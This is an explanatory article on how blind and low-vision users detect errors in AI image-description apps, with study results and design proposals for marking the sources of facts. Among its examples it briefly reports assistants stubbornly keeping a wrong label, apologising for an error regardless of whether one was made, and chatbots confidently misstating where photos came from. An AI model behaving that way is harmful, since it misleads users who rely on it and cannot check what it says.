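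Checking an answer against context also fails when a wrong answer makes sense. Seeing AI told one user that some paperwork was due on October 1st, but the form said "10/01", which in this case meant January 10th. The user could not tell from the spoken sentence that the app had interpreted the date instead of reading it out as written.

Touch and sound provide evidence that doesn't depend on the photo. One participant's app said a package might be an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant could feel three corn cobs under cellophane. Another shakes cans to tell beans from corn or tomatoes. A third rejected an app's claim that a shirt was light blue, because the material felt like that of the lavender one. Smell helps with some foods, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that when a user asks about ripe fruit, an app should tell them to check the fruit's softness and smell.

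*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how well 12 blind and low-vision people caught a phone app's errors when they could hold the object. Each participant was sent 15 grocery products at home and an app trained to recognise them. Participants knew which 15 products they had. They photographed each one, heard the app's label and said whether it was right, then repeated the task.

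The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors. They did no better in the second round, although they decided faster. Some products, such as the cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, had the same shape, texture and weight, so participants couldn't tell them apart by touch.

These were favourable conditions, with only 15 possible answers and every object within reach. Four of the participants also had some sight beyond light perception, though they were legally blind. A current VLM would mislabel fewer products than this app, which used an older kind of image classifier, but the remaining errors could be just as hard to detect by touch.

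Many participants didn't routinely check the results. Hong and Kacorri asked each person about every app they used regularly, and in nine of the 20 combinations of person and app, the person never verified what the app said. One said, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it." Others saw no need because they found errors easy to spot. They were often talking about text, where garbled words do reveal errors, but the product test results suggest that people can miss more than they realise.

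### A second app, or the same question again

Blind users often check a description by running the photo through another app or feature. One participant interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues photographed a room, and one app reported a clock while the other reported a hat. The disagreement was a useful warning, but the participant still didn't know whether the object was a clock, a hat or something else. Another participant already knew roughly how the buttons on a grill were arranged and could tell that Be My AI had them in the wrong order. Seeing AI couldn't help check the order, because it was designed to read text and the buttons were marked with symbols.

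Asking the same model again gives even weaker evidence, because the answer may change with the wording alone. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked Gemini about an outfit. Gemini answered that the clothes didn't really match when asked "Do they match?", but called the outfit "a fairly standard casual combination" when asked "Do they go well with each other?"

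Challenging an answer isn't a reliable way to check it either. Be My AI described one user's white cane as a hiking pole, and kept to this even when the user asked whether it might be a white cane. When another user told the app that it had misread the extension number on an office phone, it apologised, but it might have done the same if the user had been wrong. That user had found the mistake with a much better check, by calling the number and reaching the school counsellor's line.

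Chen and colleagues built a tool that automates the comparison. It sends a photo to three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) three times each. Another model merges the nine descriptions into one that shows the alternatives, such as "red or pink", and writes a summary of where they agree, where they disagree and what only some mention. Fifteen blind or low-vision people tried to spot unreliable claims about nine difficult images, with up to four minutes for each. They saw a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged version with its summary for the other three.

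| | One description | List of nine | Merged, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged, in total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Fifteen people, each given three images, flagged only seven false claims in total when they had a single description of each image, and 63 when they had a version that merged nine descriptions. The proportion of mistaken flags also fell. This large increase somewhat exaggerates how much better people became at detecting errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. The share of all errors that people caught would be a fairer measure.

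Participants who saw a single description mostly flagged claims for lacking detail (13 of 24 flags), and sometimes for tentative wording (5 of 24). One participant found a chart description very reliable because it contained no suggestive language such as "perhaps", but that description was among those with the most factual errors. These cues, which the VizWiz-LF raters also relied on, led people away from the real mistakes.

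Participants who saw several descriptions relied almost entirely on disagreement between them, which accounted for 112 of the 118 flags in the merged version. Disagreement is a better cue, but it can also mislead. People read agreement as a sign of safety, and one said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". They also distrusted details that only some models mentioned. One participant flagged a correct figure for Romania on a map because other models had left it out.

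Both habits could mislead people when models add outside information. People may doubt an obscure but true fact about a dish because only one model mentions it, and trust a popular myth because three models repeat it.

### When agreement means little

Comparing models' answers works well when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each misread a number on 20% of photos, their errors are independent, and a misreading is equally likely to produce any of ten wrong numbers. Both are right on 64% of photos, and both give the same wrong number on only 0.4% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). When they agree, they are wrong about 0.6% of the time (0.4/64.4), so agreement is strong evidence that the reading is correct.

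Now suppose that the number is illegible on 20% of photos, and that both models then give the same typical figure, which is wrong for those products. The models agree on every photo but are wrong on 20% of them. Consulting a second model doesn't help the user find these errors, but it probably makes the user more confident.

Real cases will fall between these extremes. In the study of product photos, three of four models mistook the same Sprite Zero for Pepsi Zero, so a user who compared two of those three would have seen them agree on the wrong answer.

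A second app may not provide an independent check. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues write that both Seeing AI and Be My AI use models like GPT-4V, and apps that use the same model, or models with similar training, will tend to make similar errors. If baking instructions are illegible in a photo, taking a new one is more useful than sending the old one to another app, because the new photo can show the missing print. It also helps the user judge the first answer. If the app confidently gave 190 °C from the blurred photo but reads 200 °C from a sharp one, the first figure did not come from the label.

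### Asking a sighted person

Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues planned to involve a trusted sighted person when accuracy or security was important. For smaller matters, they asked whoever was around. Be My AI's description of a staff room included a vending machine, which one teacher thought unlikely because none of the teacher's previous schools had had one there. A colleague confirmed that it was real. Checking a description against context can therefore also lead someone to doubt a correct one.

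Some people also check an app's answers with a sighted person to learn when they can trust it later. One participant checked an app's readings with a partner and found that it did badly on colourful packaging. Knowing this makes later use of the app a little safer, even when no sighted person is present.

A sighted person with the package is the best available check on its label. But people may not have one nearby, and asking can mean giving up privacy. Prescriptions and bank letters are among the things people least want to show anyone, even though a second reader is most valuable for such documents. In the survey by Hanuschock and Silverman, 60% of the people who used visual descriptions would rather have an AI than a human read sensitive material to them if the tool didn't save or share the images. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users preferred the AI.

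The sighted person also has to check the right claim. If the cook asks a neighbour "Is this a lasagne?", the neighbour will say yes, and the wrong baking time will go unnoticed. Before mentioning the app's answer, the cook would do better to ask the neighbour to read the cooking instructions aloud.

### Which claims each check can reach

The claims in the made-up answer about the half-blurred lasagne box need quite different checks. The table is for a user who has the box and wants to keep it closed.

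| Claim | Touch, sound or smell | Second model, same photo | Text search | Sighted person with the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a frozen spinach lasagne | Confirms a cold box, but not what is in it | Useful, because the name is legible | Can confirm that the product exists | Reliable |
| The label is green | No help | Useful | Little help | Reliable |
| It probably serves two | Weight gives a hint | Weak | Useful if the maker lists the product | Reliable, if the box gives a number |
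| Lasagne comes from Emilia-Romagna | No help | Weak, since models learn from similar text | Best check | No help, unless the person knows or looks it up |
| Bake at 190 °C for 45 minutes | No help | Possibly misleading | Useful only for exactly this product | Reliable |

The claim about the lasagne's origin is one of the fairer ones for a blind user, because sighted people cannot confirm it by looking at the box either, and anyone with a screen reader can search for it. One interview participant already does something similar, typing unfamiliar brand names into a search engine to see whether they exist. However, the search helps only if the user has the right name for the dish.

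A false claim about an origin is also unlikely to hurt anyone, but few people would bother to check it, so the user may believe and repeat it.

A dose or a baking time is harder to check in nearly every way. Nobody can feel or smell it, and a general source or a second model may give only the typical value. The user could search the maker's website, but would first need to know the brand, the variety and sometimes the size, and the app may also have got any of these wrong. For a medicine, a pharmacist who knows the prescription can give the dose over the phone without relying on the photo, but a user who is given a wrong dose within the normal range has no reason to call.

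### When looking at the picture doesn't help anyone

Sighted people face the same difficulty whenever a claim concerns something the image doesn't show. A common example is a news photo shared online without its original caption. The viewer can see soldiers in a street, but usually can't tell when the photo was taken, who took it or which conflict it shows.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) describes a test of seven chatbots by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The seven included ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, according to an AFP report carried by RNZ (2025). The researchers showed each chatbot ten photos and asked whether each was real, and where, when and by whom it had been taken. The photos were by photojournalists from well-known agencies and showed events that often attract misinformation. None of the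 chatbots consistently identified the photos' origins. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by running a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online, and following the links to pages that give its source.

A photo's location is sometimes easier for a model to identify than other details, because it can be inferred from landmarks, signs or vegetation. Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public sources, ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, while Google Lens, a visual search tool, beat most of the other models. Chatbots can therefore be useful for suggesting where to look, but an answer that names the right city can still be wrong about other things. For example, a model may recognise a square in Tehran but link the photo to the wrong protest.

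Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, later found similar mistakes in major chatbots. In February 2026 it began asking them about claims it was about to publish articles on, and in the first five months it identified 39 major errors. Some chatbots said that pictures and footage came from Iran or Israel when they didn't, and most of those asked about an AI-generated image of an aircraft window accepted it as real. The count doesn't give an error rate, and Full Fact chose claims that were already causing confusion. But the errors show that newer chatbots make false statements about where pictures come from, including during a war, when people are especially likely to ask.

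The chatbots also gave users little warning. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested them with AI-generated material. ChatGPT disclosed in 2.5% of cases that it couldn't detect such content, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. The tests concerned fakes, not the origins of real photos, but a user who asks where a photo was taken needs the same kind of disclosure.

Some of the chatbots in Full Fact's test corrected their answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. The pictures were the same, but the chatbots now had a written source. Someone who asked on the first day would have had to find such a source without the chatbots' help.

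## Deciding what outside information to give and how to mark it

An assistant that used only what the photo shows would avoid many errors, but it would fail people whose questions need outside facts. Examples include "How do I make this boxed cake?", from Huh and colleagues, and the diary participant's question about where a bottle of Greek alcohol came from.

Some people also want facts they haven't asked for. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues interviewed a woman who would have liked instructions for using a product once the app had identified it. Another participant wanted the app to draw on a product database, so that it could answer many questions from one picture of a package. Photographing every side of a package is hard for a blind person, and much of the printed information is also on the maker's website.

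### Do people want the extras?

Huh and colleagues asked eight blind and low-vision people to compare crowd workers' short answers with expert describers' long ones. The participants preferred the long answers "75% more often", which could mean in 75% of the comparisons or, read literally, 1.75 times as often as the short ones (64% of the comparisons). The preference was statistically significant either way. Short answers did better when the question was about a single attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt.

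The survey isn't good evidence for adding recipes. The experts spent far longer on each answer than the crowd workers did, so the long answers were probably better in other ways too. The experts also took most of their additions from the photo.

In the larger VizWiz-LF rating study, every group ranked the answers from GPT-4V and the experts above Gemini's shorter ones, often because the longer answers contained more information. But when blind and low-vision raters judged relevance alone, they preferred Gemini's answers. They complained, for instance, that GPT-4V described a shirt's surroundings when the question was about the shirt's colour. Such details came from the picture, so the complaints are evidence against irrelevant detail in general but don't show how people feel about outside facts.

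In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2022) divided the content of chart descriptions into four levels: how the chart is built, its statistics, its overall patterns, and context from outside the chart, such as the political event behind a sudden drop. They asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers which levels were most useful. Sighted readers valued the outside context more than blind readers did, and many blind readers objected to descriptions that interpreted the data for them.

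Guidelines for describers recommend some of the same caution. For audio description, the spoken narration that accompanies films and plays, the American Council of the Blind advises describing what is visible and leaving the interpretation to the listener. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, instead call for a text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image. The text for a news photo of a politician may therefore need to include the politician's name, even though a stranger couldn't get it from the photo.

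Adding a name to a description is different from adding an interpretation. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues would "rather have more information than not", but found it manipulative when the app called a scene a "warm setting". An assistant could respect both wishes by giving her the facts she needs without telling her how to feel about them.

### What 418 conversations with Be My AI show

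The University of Maryland study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues included 11 blind people, four of them totally blind and seven legally blind. In the lab, each person used Be My AI for five tasks, such as finding an exit door, and learned ways to steer its replies. These included asking for less detail and explaining the purpose of a question. Participants then used the app on their own for ten days, kept a diary, and discussed the results in an interview. The study collected 55 conversations from the lab sessions and 363 from the diaries.

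| | Lab | Diary |
|---|---|---|
| Median words from the user per conversation | 20 | 10 |
| Median words from the app per conversation | 242 | 160 |

Of the 363 diary conversations, 286 (79%) were fairly short and gave the participant what they needed. Another 53 were fairly short but failed, often because the photo didn't include the necessary information. The remaining 24 took 8 to 21 rounds, with mixed results.

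Long replies were a nuisance mainly when people already had a question in mind. Because Be My AI described each new photo before accepting a question, more than half of the participants had to listen to material they didn't want. A woman searching for her television remote would rather have heard only that it wasn't in the picture, so she could move on to the next photo. Another participant repeatedly told the app to describe one thing "and nothing else around it". Some participants suggested a setting for when they were in a hurry.

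At other times, people wanted an overview first and details on request. When one woman tried to read a large restaurant menu, the app kept leaving out sections. She would have liked it to list the sections and ask which one she wanted. People also differed in how much detail they wanted. One man who had lost his sight later in life wanted precise shades of colour, while a woman blind from birth wanted only broad categories such as black or red.

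The study is small, covers one app, and doesn't separate outside facts from visible details. The researchers had also taught the participants to control the app's replies. The findings still give good reason to answer the question first and offer background afterwards, wherever it comes from.

### Four questions before adding a fact

A developer can combine these findings into a sequence of checks:

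1. Did the user ask for the fact, or does their goal require it?
2. What would happen if it were wrong?
3. Does the photo identify the thing precisely enough?
4. Can the assistant look the fact up?

Nobody seems to have tested this sequence as a whole. It makes sense to start with the request because that can make the other three checks unnecessary. If the user asks what is in the box and hasn't mentioned a meal or a trip to Italy, the assistant can leave out the claim about Emilia-Romagna without checking whether it is true.

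Users may ask for outside information indirectly. In the Maryland lab sessions, one woman asked how many grams of protein a product contained, then changed her question to "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" Answering the second question requires the numbers on the label and some outside knowledge about diets. Another participant found that Be My AI remembered his stated purpose when he sent more pictures, so he didn't have to repeat it.

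The cost of an error then determines how sure the assistant should be. Let *p* be the chance that a fact is right, *b* its benefit if right, *c* the harm if wrong, and *l* the cost of listening to it. Adding the fact is worthwhile on average if:

p × b − (1 − p) × c − l > 0, which means p > (c + l) / (b + c)

The values below are invented, with the cost of listening to one sentence set at 1:

| Fact | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Chance of being right must exceed |
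|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of lasagne, requested | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| Origin of lasagne, not requested | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| Baking time, requested, stated as the maker's | 10 | 20 | 70% |
| Baking time, requested, marked as typical | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Dose of a medicine, requested | 10 | 1,000 | 99.1% |

With these numbers, the unrequested fact about the lasagne's origin isn't worth adding even if it is certain to be right, because its small benefit only just makes up for the time it takes to hear. Marking the baking time as typical lowers the threshold because the user is more likely to check it, so an error does less harm. But the arithmetic doesn't justify presenting a typical time as the maker's, because that would misstate the source even if the number were right.

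The thresholds are only useful if the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. The threshold for a dose is 99.1%, which is higher than the accuracy a developer could reasonably assume from a blurred photo. When Maryland participants asked for advice about medicines, Be My AI rightly referred them to professionals. It also avoided guessing the size of a sofa or the depth of snow, though a rough estimate might have been useful.

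The assistant must identify the product more precisely for some facts than for others. Recognising a lasagne is enough to say where the dish comes from, but giving the baking time requires identifying the brand, the variety and usually the size. An overall confidence score for "frozen spinach lasagne" could be very high even if the model cannot tell which of two spinach lasagnes is in the photo.

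The assistant should usually ask for another photo before searching the web for something printed on the package. In the Maryland diaries, about 5.5% of the conversations contained a question that the app never had enough information to answer, and in another 10.4% extra photos solved the problem, so they helped in about two thirds of these cases. A sharp picture of the back of the box is also better evidence than a web page, because it shows the instructions for the product the person is holding.

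### Looking up a fact about a pictured thing

If another photo doesn't help, an assistant with web access can try to find the information elsewhere. For the lasagne, the process would have five steps:

1. Crop the photo to the box and read anything that identifies it, such as the brand, variety, weight or barcode.
2. Search for the product by its text or barcode, or by reverse image search.
3. Compare the best match with the photo, including the size and any other details that could distinguish similar products.
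4. Open the maker's page and find the baking instructions.
5. Give the instructions, along with their source and the exact product they apply to.

Ma and colleagues tested two ways of looking up information with 21 models on their VC-VQA questions. In the simple method, a program made one search using the picture and the question together, then gave the model the most similar image, its caption and a related paragraph. In the other, a planning model repeatedly chose whether to crop the picture, search for images or search for text, until it had enough evidence. Both methods searched a fixed collection of Wikipedia pages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

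| Model | No search | One search | Planned search | Given the right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.3 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5 | 47.4 | 52.2 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.5 | 49.0 | 53.5 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 89.9 |

Planned search helped every model, but the strongest one gained only 4.8 points from it, compared with 32.8 when it had the right evidence. Finding the right sentence or picture is still the hard part, so connecting an assistant to a search engine may not make the information it adds reliable.

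Accuracy also depends on which search tools the model has. On the open web, Qwen3.6-27B answered 54.8% of the questions correctly with all five of its tools, and 48.7% without reverse image search, which it used to identify what was in the picture. Without ordinary image search, it scored 44.1%, lower than the 46.5% it scored with no search.

Scores fell most on questions whose answers were in other photos, from 53.2% without search to 30.8% with it. The model may have used irrelevant text instead of a decent guess, or it may have declined to answer when the text didn't help. The published scores don't show which. Either way, an assistant with the wrong tools can do worse by searching than by relying on its memory.

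Search can also find accurate information about the wrong thing. Suppose a company sells its spinach lasagne in a 400-gram tray and a one-kilogram tray, with nearly identical fronts. The user has the small tray, but the image search matches the large one, and the assistant quotes the company's baking time for the large tray. The linked page contains the exact words the assistant quoted, so checking the citation won't reveal the mistake.

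Ma and colleagues didn't count wrong matches separately, so we don't know how often this happens. Several precautions would reduce the risk. A barcode usually distinguishes pack sizes as well as brands, so the assistant should use it when it is legible. If several products fit the photo, it should ask which one the user has. It should also name the match in its answer, as in "for the 400-gram tray". A blind cook can't compare the packaging with a picture on a website, but can easily tell a small tray from one that weighs a kilogram, and so could notice a wrong match.

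### Saying where a fact came from

People may assume that anything an app tells them about a package is printed on it. One Maryland participant trusted Be My AI's reading of package text because "the app would not invent information". That assumption is risky. When shown a container of oregano, ChatGPT's live video chat described typical ingredients instead of reading the label, according to a11y-paradise's research summary *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*.

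Different openings for each source would make the distinction audible:

| Source of the claim | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Text the model can read in the photo | "The label says it contains milk." |
| An inference from the photo | "From the size of the box, it probably serves two." |
| General knowledge | "Products like this usually take 45 minutes or more." |
| A page the assistant has found | "The maker's website gives 60 minutes for the 400-gram tray." |

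The wording helps only if it is accurate. A model that invents a baking time can also write "the label says" in front of it, and in the chart study, Gemini labelled outside knowledge as derived from the chart. The developer should therefore check the claim separately. For example, a text-recognition program could search the photo for "190", and the assistant could use "the label says" only if the number is there and belongs to the cooking instructions. The program will sometimes fail to read stylised or curved print, but then the assistant can ask for another photo.

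Stated uncertainty has a similar purpose. One participant in the diary study suggested the wording "based on what I see, this is probably...", and another wanted best-effort estimates of eye colour or emotion, with caveats, instead of no answer. However, the VizWiz-LF raters found answers with stated uncertainty less believable. Training an assistant to maximise trust ratings could therefore remove the warnings that users need.

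An experiment with text answers suggests that such warnings can work. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

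That experiment did not use images or test blind users' reactions. In the closest study of blind and low-vision people, participants caught more false claims when a tool showed them where several descriptions disagreed. No study seems to have tested whether they treat claims introduced by "the label says" differently from those introduced by "products like this usually". Researchers could test this by giving people answers with a few planted errors, with and without the source phrases, and recording which claims they check. Ideally, the phrases would lead people to check the guesses more often without checking everything else more often too.

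Where the warning goes also matters. If "I may be wrong" comes at the end of five sentences, the listener can't tell which one to doubt. "I can't read the baking time" is much more useful because it identifies the missing fact and suggests what to photograph next.

Some apps already let users choose how much to hear, through buttons such as "more info" in Seeing AI and "Ask more" in Be My AI. Google's Guided Vision feature in Gemini Live describes the view from an Android phone's camera for blind and low-vision users, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). These features address the amount of information, but they don't by themselves show which parts of a longer reply came from the picture.

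Developers also state limits for particular uses. Besides its warning about medicines, Be My Eyes has terms of service that exclude using Be My AI as a mobility aid. These general warnings are necessary, but a person who has read them still can't tell whether the baking time in a particular answer came from the label.

### Nine proposed behaviours for a visual assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used their diary study and earlier research to propose nine behaviours for models that assist blind and low-vision people. They suggest teaching models these behaviours through training examples and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), and letting users adjust them in the settings. The last column applies each behaviour to the lasagne.

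| Behaviour | What the assistant would do | With the lasagne |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral factual communication | Leave out emotional or subjective remarks unless the user wants them | Call it a spinach lasagne, not a delicious one |
| Adaptive communication protocols | Agree with the user on the amount of detail and the vocabulary | Remember whether the user likes background facts |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Find out the user's goal and give only what serves it | Ask whether the user wants to cook it |
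| Content quality guidance | Explain how to get a better picture | Tell the user how to get the blurred print in focus |
| Comprehensive information provision | Offer a best effort with caveats instead of leaving out uncertain information | Give a typical baking time, marked as typical |
| Contextual self-awareness | Adapt to the user's abilities and situation | Accept spoken questions while the user is cooking |
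| Privacy protection | Warn about private details in the picture | Mention an address on a delivery label |
| Transparent uncertainty handling | State how confident it is and what it can't do | Say that the cooking instructions are illegible |
| Graceful hand-off | Refer the user to a better source | Suggest the maker or a sighted volunteer |

These are proposals, and the study didn't test a model that followed them. Two of them also conflict, because goal-oriented collaboration calls for leaving out anything the user doesn't need, while comprehensive provision calls for including uncertain information. A model could reconcile them by choosing which facts to cover based on the user's goal, then giving its best answer on those facts, with caveats where it is uncertain. For example, it would estimate a baking time for a cook who wants one but leave it out for someone sorting the freezer.

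A caveat is most useful when it comes with a check the user can make. One of the paper's example sentences tells the user that a cake appears to be chocolate but that they should check the label for allergens. That is poor advice for someone using the app because they can't read the label. The advice to check fruit by its softness and smell is better, because a blind person can follow it immediately.

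The hand-off example is also becoming dated. In it, the assistant says it has no access to instruction manuals and tells the user to find one online. An assistant with web search could look for the manual itself, then refer the user to the manufacturer if it couldn't confirm the model number.

### The lasagne answer, rewritten

The user asked only what the product was, but the original answer had five sentences. The replies below, which are invented like the original, depend on what the user asks and what the assistant can find out.

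| Situation | Reply |
|---|---|
| The user asks what it is | "It's a frozen spinach lasagne. Would you like help with the cooking instructions?" |
| The user asks how long to bake it | "I can't read the instructions because the lower half of the label is blurred. Try another photo with the phone a little farther away." |
| A new photo is sharp | "The label says to bake it at 200 °C for 60 minutes." |
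| New photos don't help, but a search finds the product in one size only | "The maker's website gives 200 °C and 60 minutes for its 400-gram spinach lasagne. I can't read the weight on your box, so check that it feels like a small tray." |
| The search doesn't find the product | "I couldn't find the instructions for this one. Frozen lasagnes usually bake at about 190 °C for 45 minutes or more, so make sure the middle is piping hot before you eat it." |
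| The user asks where lasagne comes from | "Lasagne is usually associated with Emilia-Romagna in Italy. That's general knowledge, not something I read on the box." |

The first reply leaves out the green label, the number of servings, the dish's origin and the baking time. It also leaves out the blur, because the user hasn't yet asked about anything the blur hides. Blind and low-vision raters also found such remarks repetitive. The offer of help lets a hungry user continue quickly.

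The reply for a failed search is the hardest to get right because the temperature and time it gives may be wrong for this tray, and a listener in a noisy kitchen could easily remember "190" and "45 minutes" and miss the word "usually". The assistant therefore starts by saying that it couldn't find the instructions, and ends with a test that would catch an underbaked lasagne. If the package held medicine, the user would have no such test, so the assistant should leave out the typical dose and suggest calling a pharmacist.
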